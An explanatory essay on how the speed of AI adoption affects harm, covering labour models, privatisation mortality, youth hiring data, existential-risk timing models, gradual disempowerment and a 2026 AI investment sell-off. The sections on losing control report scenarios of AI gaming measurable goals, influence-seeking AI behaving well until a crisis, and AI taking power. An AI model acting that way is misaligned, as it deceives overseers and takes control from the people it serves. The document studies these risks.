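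This fits with Lehr and Restrepo's finding about slower progress. Beraja and Zorzi want firms to adopt an existing technology more slowly, and their argument gives no reason to want the technology invented later. Their argument also suggests that automation at the same speed would do less harm in a country where displaced workers have savings or can borrow.

### When workers run out of islands

In both models, displaced workers eventually find something better to do. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh drop that assumption in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do every task a person can.

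Korinek and Suh model an economy in which machines take over tasks in order of complexity, starting with the simplest. Automation tends to lower wages by pushing workers into fewer tasks, while investment in more machines tends to raise them by making the remaining human work more valuable. What happens to wages therefore depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to the growth of capital.

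Suppose there are 100 tasks, 100 workers, and enough machines to do the work of 300 people. If machines can do 50 of the tasks, there is enough machine capacity to do the work of 6 people on each automated task, and there are 2 workers for each of the others. Workers are scarce, so they earn more than the equivalent machine work would cost. If the number of tasks machines can do rises to 90 overnight, there are 10 workers for each of the 10 remaining tasks, but only enough machine capacity to do the work of 3.3 people on each automated one. Workers are now plentiful, so some have to take automated tasks, where they can earn no more than the equivalent machine work costs.

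Workers would become scarce again only if the stock of machines more than tripled, to over 900. Investors might build that many if automation takes twenty years to spread from 50 tasks to 90, but they almost certainly won't if it takes two, and wages will fall. Speed therefore matters a great deal in this range because machines take time to build, however quickly people can retrain.

If machines learn all 100 tasks, no amount of investment makes workers scarce, and wages collapse whether automation is fast or slow. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages eventually collapse whether full automation happens within 5 years or within 20. Wages can keep rising forever only if human work includes an endless supply of ever more complex tasks, and there are always enough that machines can't do. Nobody knows whether human work is like that. A longer transition would at least give people more years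 of wages and governments more time to find another way to share what the machines produce.

### Privatisation and deaths after communism

The most serious charge against rapid economic change is that it kills people. After communism collapsed, death rates among working-age men rose steeply in Russia and several of its neighbours, but much less or not at all in countries such as the Czech Republic and Poland. Russian death rates rose about 40 percent between 1990 and 1994.

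David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee blamed the speed of privatisation for part of the difference in *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (2009). They compared death rates among men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within two years. Mass privatisation went together with a 12.8 percent rise in male deaths, with an uncertainty range of about 8 to 18 percent. They suggested that men died because they lost their jobs. They found no clear link between mass privatisation and male deaths in countries where more than 45 percent of people belonged to a social organisation such as a church or trade union.

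John Earle and Scott Gehlbach (2010) reanalysed the data in *Mass Privatization and the Postcommunist Mortality Crisis*. The link between mass privatisation and deaths did not hold up when they recalculated which countries had mass-privatised and when, allowed a short delay between the policy and any deaths, or accounted for each country's existing mortality trend. The last of these matters most, because a country where deaths were already rising would have looked worse after 1992 whether or not it privatised. Earle and Gehlbach also compared regions within Russia and found no sign that privatisation increased deaths in the early 1990s. They found little support for the idea that privatisation raised mortality through unemployment.

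Another explanation is alcohol. Between 1985 and 1988 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ran a campaign against drinking, which kept many heavy drinkers alive for a few more years. *The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2013) uses regional records from 1978 to 2000 and concludes that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the later deaths.

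Later research revived a narrower version of the original claim. In *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns in post-Soviet Russia* (2017), Aytalina Azarova and colleagues, including the three who wrote the 2009 paper, studied 20 Russian towns that each depended on one industry. They interviewed roughly 14,000 people about their relatives' lives and deaths. Working-age men in the towns that privatised fast had 13 percent higher mortality than men in the slower towns, after allowing for drinking, smoking and poverty. Because the anti-alcohol campaign was national, it is less likely to explain a difference between Russian towns. But the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 26 percent, and struggling factories may have been privatised fastest.

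In *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (2023), Gábor Scheiring and colleagues studied lost industrial jobs rather than ownership. They found higher male mortality in Hungarian and Russian towns where industry had declined more, partly because men drank dangerously to cope. This is mostly evidence about the size of the loss rather than its speed.

The 12.8 percent figure shouldn't be used to measure the harm caused by speed, because it depends too much on how the comparison is set up. It is still plausible that fast privatisation killed men in towns with one big employer, where people who lost their jobs had nowhere else to work. For AI, the closest parallel would be a town that depends on one call centre for jobs.

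### Is there an adaptive limit for AI?

Some people who want slower AI development argue that an economy has an adaptive limit, a maximum rate at which it can absorb new technology. Contracts, prices, training and laws all take years to change. On this view, progress faster than the limit adds risk but no benefit.

In one version of the argument, society needs 5 to 10 years to absorb the first ChatGPT, because a university course takes 3 to 6 years, people change jobs every 5 to 10, and large government projects take 2 to 10. On that reasoning, OpenAI could have held back GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, until between 2028 and 2033 without society losing anything. The proposed remedy is to cap growth in the compute used for the largest training runs at 58 percent a year, so that it doubles no faster than every 18 months. Recently it has doubled about every six.

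Progress beyond the limit still brings some benefit, contrary to the argument that it brings none. A programmer who switches to a better model gets better code that afternoon, even if the rest of the economy takes a decade to reorganise. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, workers adjust far more slowly than that argument assumes, and slower progress still makes the economy poorer.

The argument also assumes that each new model needs its own 5 to 10 years of adjustment. But a law firm that first buys AI in 2026 will start with the current model, not the 2022 version, and most of what it learns will still be useful with the next one. The usual length of a degree or a job is also a poor guide to how fast people can adapt when they must. In 2020, for example, many governments set up wage support for furloughed workers within weeks.

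For displaced workers, though, 5 to 10 years may be far too short. If 2.7 percent of them move to a different kind of work each year, 76 percent are still in the same kind after a decade, or about 63 percent allowing for retirements. The pace of change that people can adapt to probably differs by group, since software users adjust in days, firms in years and displaced workers in decades.

### Young workers since ChatGPT

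*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides some direct evidence of how labour markets are adjusting to AI. It uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month, and finds no widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at the firms in the data rose by about 6 percent overall and by 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

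Workers aged 22 to 25 fared worse. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. This happened mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and did not appear where they mostly use it as an aid.

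Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is smaller in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which supports an AI effect by making expensive borrowing a less convincing explanation.

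French employers have also been hiring fewer young people. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* reports on a study by the Banque de France and the business school HEC Paris. Between November 2022 and March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The drop was 42 percent among young software developers.

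But fewer young people were leaving permanent jobs too. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports that departures fell by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations. When fewer people leave, an employer needs fewer hires to stay the same size, so the fall in hiring overstates the fall in jobs. Of about 6,000 firms, roughly 600 used AI heavily, and the researchers found no significant drop in total employment at those firms. They measured AI use only in early 2026, well after the hiring gap opened, so they couldn't show that AI caused the gap.

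Canadian figures suggest that AI is not driving the decline in youth hiring. A Statistics Canada study compared the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months before August 2026. The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in the jobs AI could most easily replace, according to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The Bank of Canada has found a higher risk of unemployment in exposed occupations since 2019, which it attributes mainly to difficulty getting hired.

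In 2025, 35 percent of Norway's workers used generative AI, the highest share in Europe, so any effect on employment should appear there early. *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2026) reports that researchers there tried three methods and found no evidence that AI had made young workers especially vulnerable. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis does find an effect in the United States, but a smaller one than that of a shortage of openings. It attributes 2.9 percentage points of the rise in youth unemployment between April 2023 and late 2025 to the shortage and 1.1 points to employers' shift towards AI-related roles, according to Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*.

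If AI explains part of the hiring gap, the adjustment has so far been gradual for people who already have jobs but abrupt for those looking for their first. That would be a problem for estimates like Lehr and Restrepo's, which assume that each new generation can start in work that hasn't been disrupted, at no cost. In those estimates, the number of workers in disrupted routine jobs shrinks by 4.7 percent a year, and newcomers starting elsewhere account for 2 percentage points of that. In the ADP records, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was about 2 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment in every older age group had grown. So at these firms, jobs in less exposed occupations had not fully replaced the ones young people were no longer getting.

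## When slow change is the more dangerous

Displaced workers benefit from slower change because they need years to find new work. Some other harms from AI don't ease with time, so slower change may only postpone them, and can make them worse.

### When the end state is the harm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that AI far smarter than people would kill everyone. They think integrating AI slowly into society would very likely end in catastrophe too. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, a page on the book's website, they say they are predicting where AI development ends up, not how it gets there. AI might become dangerous within six months if existing systems are good enough at AI research to start a feedback loop. Or the field might stall for six years until someone has a crucial insight, which then takes another six years to mature.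 In both cases, they argue, AI keeps improving, people can't improve themselves fast enough to keep up, and power passes to the machines. Once some group of AI systems could take the planet's resources for itself, people's survival depends on whether any of those systems cares about them.

The usual reply is that a slower route gives people more chances to change course. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, but they think people can slow it enough for the world to be ready.

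Those chances are worth less if they shrink over time. Suppose people have a 10 percent chance each year of changing course, either by making AI safe or by agreeing to stop. They then have a 27 percent chance of doing so within three years and a 96 percent chance within thirty. If the yearly chance instead halves every year, because companies and governments come to depend on AI and find it harder to give up, the chance is 17 percent within three years and only 19 percent within thirty.

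The reply therefore works only if people recognise the danger, know what to do about it, and can still turn back late in the process. Yudkowsky and Soares see some value in more time, since they want governments to halt development, but they doubt it helps much while the systems keep getting stronger.

Even if they are right, slow change isn't worse than fast change. If disaster comes after 30 years instead of two, people get 28 more years of life.

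### Risk per year and risk per step

Delay adds to the danger when a risk persists for as long as a situation lasts. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* calls this a state risk, as opposed to a step risk, which comes from a single event. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligence as an example of a step risk.

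If the risk of a catastrophe is 1 percent a year, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent, over ten years, and 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2 percent, over twenty, so getting through the dangerous period faster reduces the total risk. If the danger instead comes from ten separate steps, each with a 1 percent risk, the total is 9.6 percent however long they take. Rushing those steps may even increase the risk, because people have less time to check each one.

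Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use this distinction to argue for faster technological progress. In their simplest model, the yearly risk of human extinction, or of an equally permanent loss, depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk from each level of technology is the yearly risk at that level multiplied by the years spent there, so faster progress lowers the total. They imagine returning the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. Stopping progress permanently would be even worse, because any constant yearly risk eventually leads to catastrophe.

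Speed helps in this model only if technology eventually becomes safe. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that risk might rise and then fall as a society develops, because richer societies can afford to give up more consumption for safety.

In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner also consider risk that depends on the speed of progress itself. They let the risk at any moment grow with speed raised to a power, ζ. Since the time needed to cover a given stretch of progress is proportional to 1/speed,

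total risk over the stretch ∝ speed^(ζ − 1)

The total risk, X, is the sum of the risks at every moment, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−X). Setting ζ to zero gives the simple model in which speed has no effect on the risk at any moment.

| ζ | Where the danger comes from | Effect of doubling the speed on X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Time spent exposed | Halves it |
| 1 | Each step, however fast people take it | None |
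| 2 | Steps, which are worse when close together | Doubles it |

People who want to slow AI development usually have something like the last row in mind. A company that trains a stronger model every month has little time to learn from one model's faults before it starts the next.

The case for speed also assumes that safety measures speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety policies improve on a fixed schedule. The risk at time t is A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and the denominator represents those policies. If A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative risk X is 2 and the probability of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, X grows without limit and the probability of survival falls to zero. AI safety depends partly on courts and legislatures, which faster chips don't speed up.

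In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a reason not to stop technological growth altogether. It is much weaker evidence about how fast a single technology should advance, since countries could slow AI while speeding up vaccines.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month takeoff with both kinds of risk. State risk accumulates each month because an AI model in use has repeated opportunities to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, which is dangerous in itself. Slowing down increases state risk and leaves step risk unchanged, but it also gives safety researchers more time.

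*Agreements Have a Clock* uses the same two risks and assumes that they contribute equally to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which corresponds to an X of about 1.39. If developers went at half speed and learned nothing in the extra time, the contribution from state risk would double, raising X to 2.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 87.5 percent. Half speed is therefore safer only if the extra time produces enough safety knowledge to cut X by more than a third. In the model it does, but only because the model assumes that a year of safety research can cut all later risk by 64 percent, which nobody has measured.

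Gan also found that a company could get most of the benefit without slowing capability research. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. The best plan that also slowed capability research, under the same limit on customers' losses, cut it by less than one additional percentage point.

The best speed can also differ between stages of AI development. Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, ordinary human mortality. Counting only the interests of people who already exist, Bostrom finds that it is often best to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, though a badly run pause could do more harm than good. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations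 from existing.

### Changes too slow to notice

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly observed that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured later losses from there, so nobody registered the whole decline. He called this the shifting baseline syndrome.

In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), Moore, Obradovich and colleagues used more than two billion Twitter posts from the United States to measure how fast people's baseline for normal weather shifts. People posted about unusual temperatures at first, but much less after those temperatures had recurred for a few years. They seemed to judge the weather against what they had experienced between about two and eight years earlier. Their posts sounded just as unhappy in those temperatures as before,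 so they had stopped remarking on the weather without getting used to it. If people keep judging the weather against such recent years, even large warming over this century would hardly seem unusual to them.

The same habit could hide a slow loss of human control. Suppose people compare the present with five years ago, and officials hand another 2 percent of a government's decisions to AI every year. They always see a change of 10 percentage points, whether people still make 90 percent of the decisions or only 20. If the officials handed over 40 percent in a single year, everyone would see a change of at least 40 points.

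Twitter posts about the weather are only indirect evidence about politics, and people can still care about a problem after they stop posting about it. Climate scientists also noticed the warming, because they had thermometer records going back more than a century. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how much influence people have over their institutions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control over military AI might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority. It suggests tracking such systems over long periods, as medical researchers do with patients.

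A sudden harm is easier to act on than a gradual one. In 1962 a bill to tighten American drug testing was struggling in Congress when the public learned that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Congress passed a stronger bill within months.

But people may respond only to the part of a harm that shocked them. In October 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of poisoning from the lead additive in petrol. New York and several other places then banned leaded petrol. In 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. Exhaust fumes slowly poisoned the public for about half a century before the United States began phasing out the lead.

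People can also learn from a shock only if it is small enough to survive. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano points out that people may not act on the dangers of AI until they have had a clear warning, but if companies are good at fixing small failures, the medium-sized ones that would serve as warnings may never happen. Each year without such a failure also makes the people who predicted trouble look alarmist.

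Harms that build up slowly can still end in a sudden collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how many smaller harms from AI could interact and weaken society until an outside event brings it down. Historians might blame that event, although a healthier society would have recovered from it.

### Losing control by small steps

Christiano's essay describes two ways people could lose control of AI, one slow and one sudden. In the slow scenario, AI systems get very good at achieving goals that people can easily measure. If a police force uses AI to reduce reported crime, for example, the system may learn to suppress complaints. People correct such failures for a while, but eventually the systems become too complex to correct without more AI, which also pursues measurable goals. The world keeps getting richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone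 agrees that things have gone wrong.

In the sudden story, training happens to produce AI systems that seek influence, and they behave well while that gains them more influence. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures in automated systems, and people can't recover without the machines. The slow story makes the sudden one possible, because people become that helpless only after years of handing work over. Christiano thinks fast progress makes both problems worse, but he still worries about them even if people have several years.

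*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) offers a general theory of how slow change could cause harm even if no AI system seeks power. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because none of these systems has ever been able to run without people.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, so businesses mostly sell to people who earn wages. If AI does most of the work, people have less to spend, and businesses have less reason to make what people want. This can happen without anyone intending it. If one insurer has staff check every claim and pays in three days, while its rival's AI pays in a minute, customers move to the rival and the first insurer drops the checks. Young people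 also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, which makes it more likely that AI will. People might remain well off and lose only their say in what the economy produces. In the worse case, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

Culture's reliance on living people to spread ideas has also been a safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a few lines of prompting could later get other companies' models to behave like Sydney. Sydney did little harm, but it may be an early case of a character spreading partly because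 machines reproduce it easily.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded mainly by oil need their citizens' taxes less and tend to listen to their citizens less. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and if it also had automated police, it wouldn't have to worry about officers refusing to fire on a crowd.

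We can't count on one of these systems to rescue the others, because AI may have changed it too. If a government taxed AI and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. In *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit says that specialists often make the mistake of counting on a system outside their field. An economist expects the government to solve the economic problem, without asking what AI has done to the government.

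Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of national output and of major business decisions. They also suggest requiring human oversight and taxing AI revenue. But such rules cost money, and a country that adopts them may fall behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

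### What the critics say

The theory is based on incentives and historical comparisons and has little direct evidence behind it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a possible early stage in which teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops they describe all make the problem worse, and none produces strikes, protest movements or new political parties. Jedlička expects serious conflict, possibly before very powerful AI even exists, because people react to what they think is coming. A bank can fail just because its customers believe it will. Slow progress in AI could therefore produce an abrupt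 change in society.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that those who resist will lose out to those who don't. This is plausible for a single company but less convincing for a large country whose voters all object at once.

Tom Davidson raises a different objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that people will own the companies and machines even when nobody earns a wage, so the income from AI will still go to people, though perhaps to very few of them. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI systems are aligned, meaning that the systems do what these people want, the systems would warn them that they were about to lose power, and these people would prevent it. Davidson guesses that aligned AI disempowering everyone is about ten times less likely than aligned AI leaving a tiny elite in charge, and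 also about ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Kulveit replies that ownership is only as secure as the government that enforces it. Today people who lose their savings can still earn a living, but without wages they would have nothing to fall back on. People can also keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Kulveit expects AI systems to serve institutions rather than the individuals who nominally run them.

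The royal example supports the critics in one respect, because English kings noticed that they were losing their power. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I after a civil war, and his son James II fled the country during a revolution.

Both sides expect most people to lose much of their economic and political influence. They disagree about whether a few dozen leaders would keep theirs. That matters a great deal for whether humanity as a whole loses control, but it makes little difference to a bus driver who no longer has a wage or a vote that counts.

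Davidson also thinks that people can deal with a gradual problem as it emerges, when they will understand it better and have more capable AI to help. This is the most important objection to the idea that slow change is dangerous, but it holds only if people notice the problem in time, which the weather study gives some reason to doubt, and keep enough power to fix it. For example, going on strike doesn't help workers if nobody needs their labor. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that losing influence is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of getting it back, so much depends on which powers they give up and in what order.

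### Where slowness does harm

Of the four arguments, only the one about risk per year implies that a slow transition can be worse than a fast one simply because it takes longer. It applies to dangers that last as long as a situation does, such as criminals misusing AI models already on the market, or a tense arms race that could become a war. Even then, hurrying makes sense only if the world will be safer afterwards and going faster doesn't make each step riskier. Both conditions are doubtful when developers are training AI systems that might escape human control.

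Slow change can also be worse when it is harder to notice, but mainly for harms that are spread thinly over many people and that nobody measures. A gradual loss of human influence over institutions fits that description. Job losses mostly don't, because governments publish employment figures every month.

The endpoint objection and gradual disempowerment are both sound warnings that slow change isn't necessarily safe. The endpoint objection applies to AI that nobody can control, while gradual disempowerment applies to the influence of ordinary people. The case that their leaders would lose power too is weaker. But neither argument is a reason to prefer fast change. If AI replaced people throughout the economy and government in two years, they would end up with no more influence than if it had taken forty, and they would have far less time to object.

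## A sudden end to the AI investment boom

Economists took the term "sudden stop" from a version of the same joke. In a 1995 paper on currency crises, Rudiger Dornbusch, Ilan Goldfajn and Rodrigo Valdés quoted a bankers' saying that it isn't speed that kills, it's the sudden stop. In 1998 Guillermo Calvo used the phrase for what happens to a country when foreign lenders abruptly stop funding it.

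### Why it matters that the money stops at once

Calvo started from the accounting fact that a country paying out more abroad than it earns there has to cover the gap with foreign loans and investment, or with its central bank's reserves. Suppose the gap is $50 billion a year and foreign money covers all of it, until one year none arrives. If the central bank can spare $10 billion, the country has to cut the gap by the other $40 billion at once.

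Exporters can't build new factories in a month, so people have to buy less. They cut back on local goods as well as imports, so restaurants and builders lose income but owe as much as before. Some go bankrupt, their lenders lose money, and healthy firms then find it harder to borrow. If foreign funding had shrunk by 10 billion a year, exporters would have had five years to fill the gap. Mexico lost its foreign funding at the end of 1994, and its output fell by about 6 percent the next year.

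The United States borrows in its own currency, so it is unlikely to have a crisis of that kind over AI. But similar accounting applies to a company:

investment = cash from operations + new funding + savings spent

If a cloud company earns 80 billion dollars a year from its operations, invests 100 billion and can no longer borrow the difference, it can cut investment by a fifth and carry on. Without new funding, an AI developer that loses 10 billion a year on its operations and invests 20 billion can't even pay its running costs once its savings are gone.

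The timing of a funding cut can matter more than its size. Suppose a builder borrows a billion dollars for a data centre in four equal instalments. If the lender refuses the last instalment, the builder is left with a debt of 750 million dollars and an unfinished building that earns no rent. Refusing to fund the builder's next project would do little damage, even if it withheld a full billion.

### From disappointing returns to a bust

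The largest cloud companies used to pay for their data centres mainly out of their own earnings. But the five largest were set to spend more than a trillion dollars on AI in 2025 and 2026, more than their spare cash could cover, according to *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of the Bank for International Settlements' annual report. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*, which summarises a note by the broker JM Financial, reports that investment exceeded cash from operations at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter of 2026.

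Companies have borrowed to make up the difference. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI firms raised 243 billion dollars from bonds in 2025, up from 79 billion in 2023. They have also used private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) puts those loans at over 200 billion dollars.

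The BIS report attributes the spending partly to competition. If companies believe that only a few of them will end up with most of the market, each has a reason to outspend the others, even if the industry spends more than it can earn back. Shortages of electricity and chips make this worse, because companies sign long contracts to secure supplies and still have to pay if demand is lower than expected.

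The AI industry's revenue is still far below what its spending requires. In *Bubbel Trubbel* (Krugman 2026), a conversation between three economists, Jared Bernstein put that revenue at a little under 300 billion dollars and said the industry needed 2 to 3 trillion. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The industry plans to invest about 6 trillion dollars through 2030, and its chips wear out in five or six years. Over six years, 6 trillion dollars of equipment would lose a trillion in value each year. Investors who want a 10 percent return would need up to 600 billion more a year, and the companies also have to pay for electricity and staff.

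In the same conversation, Jason Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gave two reasons for doubting that this proves a bubble. First, he called Tesla a bubble in 2017, and its shares have risen about 2,000 percent since. Second, if there is even a small chance that one AI company will take over much of the economy, its shares could be worth buying even though the investment would probably fail.

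Many of the companies also fund one another. In a circular deal, a chipmaker buys a stake in an AI developer, which commits to buying the chipmaker's chips, so the chipmaker funds part of the rise in its own sales. Nvidia has also guaranteed up to 105 billion dollars of OpenAI's data-centre leases, according to JM Financial. If OpenAI couldn't pay its rent, Nvidia could lose a major customer and have to cover the rent at the same time.

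Cloud companies increasingly have other firms build data centres and then lease them, and the BIS report notes that these long leases often include exit clauses. The clauses protect the cloud company, but if it leaves, the building's owner still has a loan to repay. The construction contractors are also financially weak.

The bust begins when AI revenue falls short of expectations and investors stop lending. Cloud companies cancel orders, so data-centre builders and suppliers can't repay their debts. Funds that have lost money on those loans then lend less to everyone, including the small and medium-sized firms that provide a large share of new jobs. A bakery chain, for example, could be unable to borrow the money to open new shops.

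It is less clear how likely the last steps are. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees judged the risks moderate, because loans to AI firms made up only about 5 percent of the average private credit fund's lending. In an undated briefing, Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, also saw little evidence of financial fragility, but expected AI spending to be vulnerable to large shocks.

The boom has grown since January, when Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees found that AI investment was about half the size of the dot-com boom in computing, relative to the economy. In November, Furman (2026) used a broader measure in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* and found that spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5 percent of American output, a larger share than the telecoms boom reached in the late 1990s.

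### The sell-off of October to December 2026

Share prices fell in several abrupt steps. Four reports describe the declines in the United States: Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026), Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide* and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The S&P 500 covers 500 large American companies, and the two Nasdaq indexes are weighted towards technology companies.

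| Date in 2026 | American share prices |
|---|---|
| Early October | The Nasdaq-100 peaks at about 31,361 |
| November 5 | The S&P 500 falls 4.4 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 5.5 percent, to 24,315, after midterm voters back limits on data centres |
| November 20 | The S&P 500 falls 3.7 percent and the Nasdaq Composite 5.3 percent, erasing the latter's gains for the year |
| November 25 | The Nasdaq-100 briefly trades 20 percent below its peak and closes 17 percent below it, at 26,047 |
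| December 4 | The S&P 500 falls 1.5 percent, to 7,297, and the Nasdaq Composite 2.4 percent, to 24,187 |

The Nasdaq Composite ended December 4 within 1 percent of its close a month earlier, despite large swings in between. Joseph Brusuelas, an economist at the consultancy RSM, said the AI bubble was "deflating" rather than bursting, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*.

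The damage was much worse in Asia, where most of the hardware comes from. According to JM Financial's figures from late November, South Korea's main index had fallen 48.5 percent from its 2026 peak and the main American index of chip shares 40.1 percent, but the S&P 500 only 8.1 percent.

Rising interest rates did much of the harm. Derek Halpenny, head of global markets research at the bank MUFG, told The Irish Times (*US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks*, 2026) that they were undermining confidence in how companies had financed the boom. Weak profits at the chipmakers were not the problem, since Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled to $115.8 billion. But that revenue comes from the spending that investors had begun to doubt, so it isn't evidence that the spending will pay off.

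OpenAI's revenue is a better test. Xinhua reported that the company's annualized sales were about 50 billion dollars at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal target. Its November funding round was also smaller and priced lower than earlier ones. JM Financial took this as a first sign that investors were pulling back from the weaker companies.

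Construction had not stopped. Forecasters still expected the four largest American cloud companies to raise their investment from about 730 billion dollars in 2026 to 935 billion in 2027. Those companies are due to publish their first plans for 2027 in late January. A large cut in those plans would be much stronger evidence of a sudden stop than the fall in share prices.

### How much damage a bust would do

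Furman estimated the boom's effect on output with the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of output. About three quarters of that excess went on imports, which don't count towards American output, so the building boom had raised output by only about 0.3 percent. Including the extra spending by people whose shares had gone up brought the total to 0.6 percent.

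If the building ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, the model implies roughly the same effect in reverse, "only faster". Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. Furman says this is nothing like a recession, but warns that it comes from just one model.

The model is nearly symmetric, so losing a dollar of investment does about as much harm as gaining one did good. Calvo's account of a sudden stop depends on asymmetry. A builder who borrowed during the boom still owes the debt after the boom ends, and can go bankrupt in a week after taking years to grow. A symmetric model will therefore tend to miss the extra damage from a sudden stop.

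Past investment booms give some reason to worry about that damage. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees compared booms such as Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining in the 2000s, and found that growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average when they ended. The slowdown was worst after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy, which suggests that a boom's size is a poor predictor of the harm its end will do.

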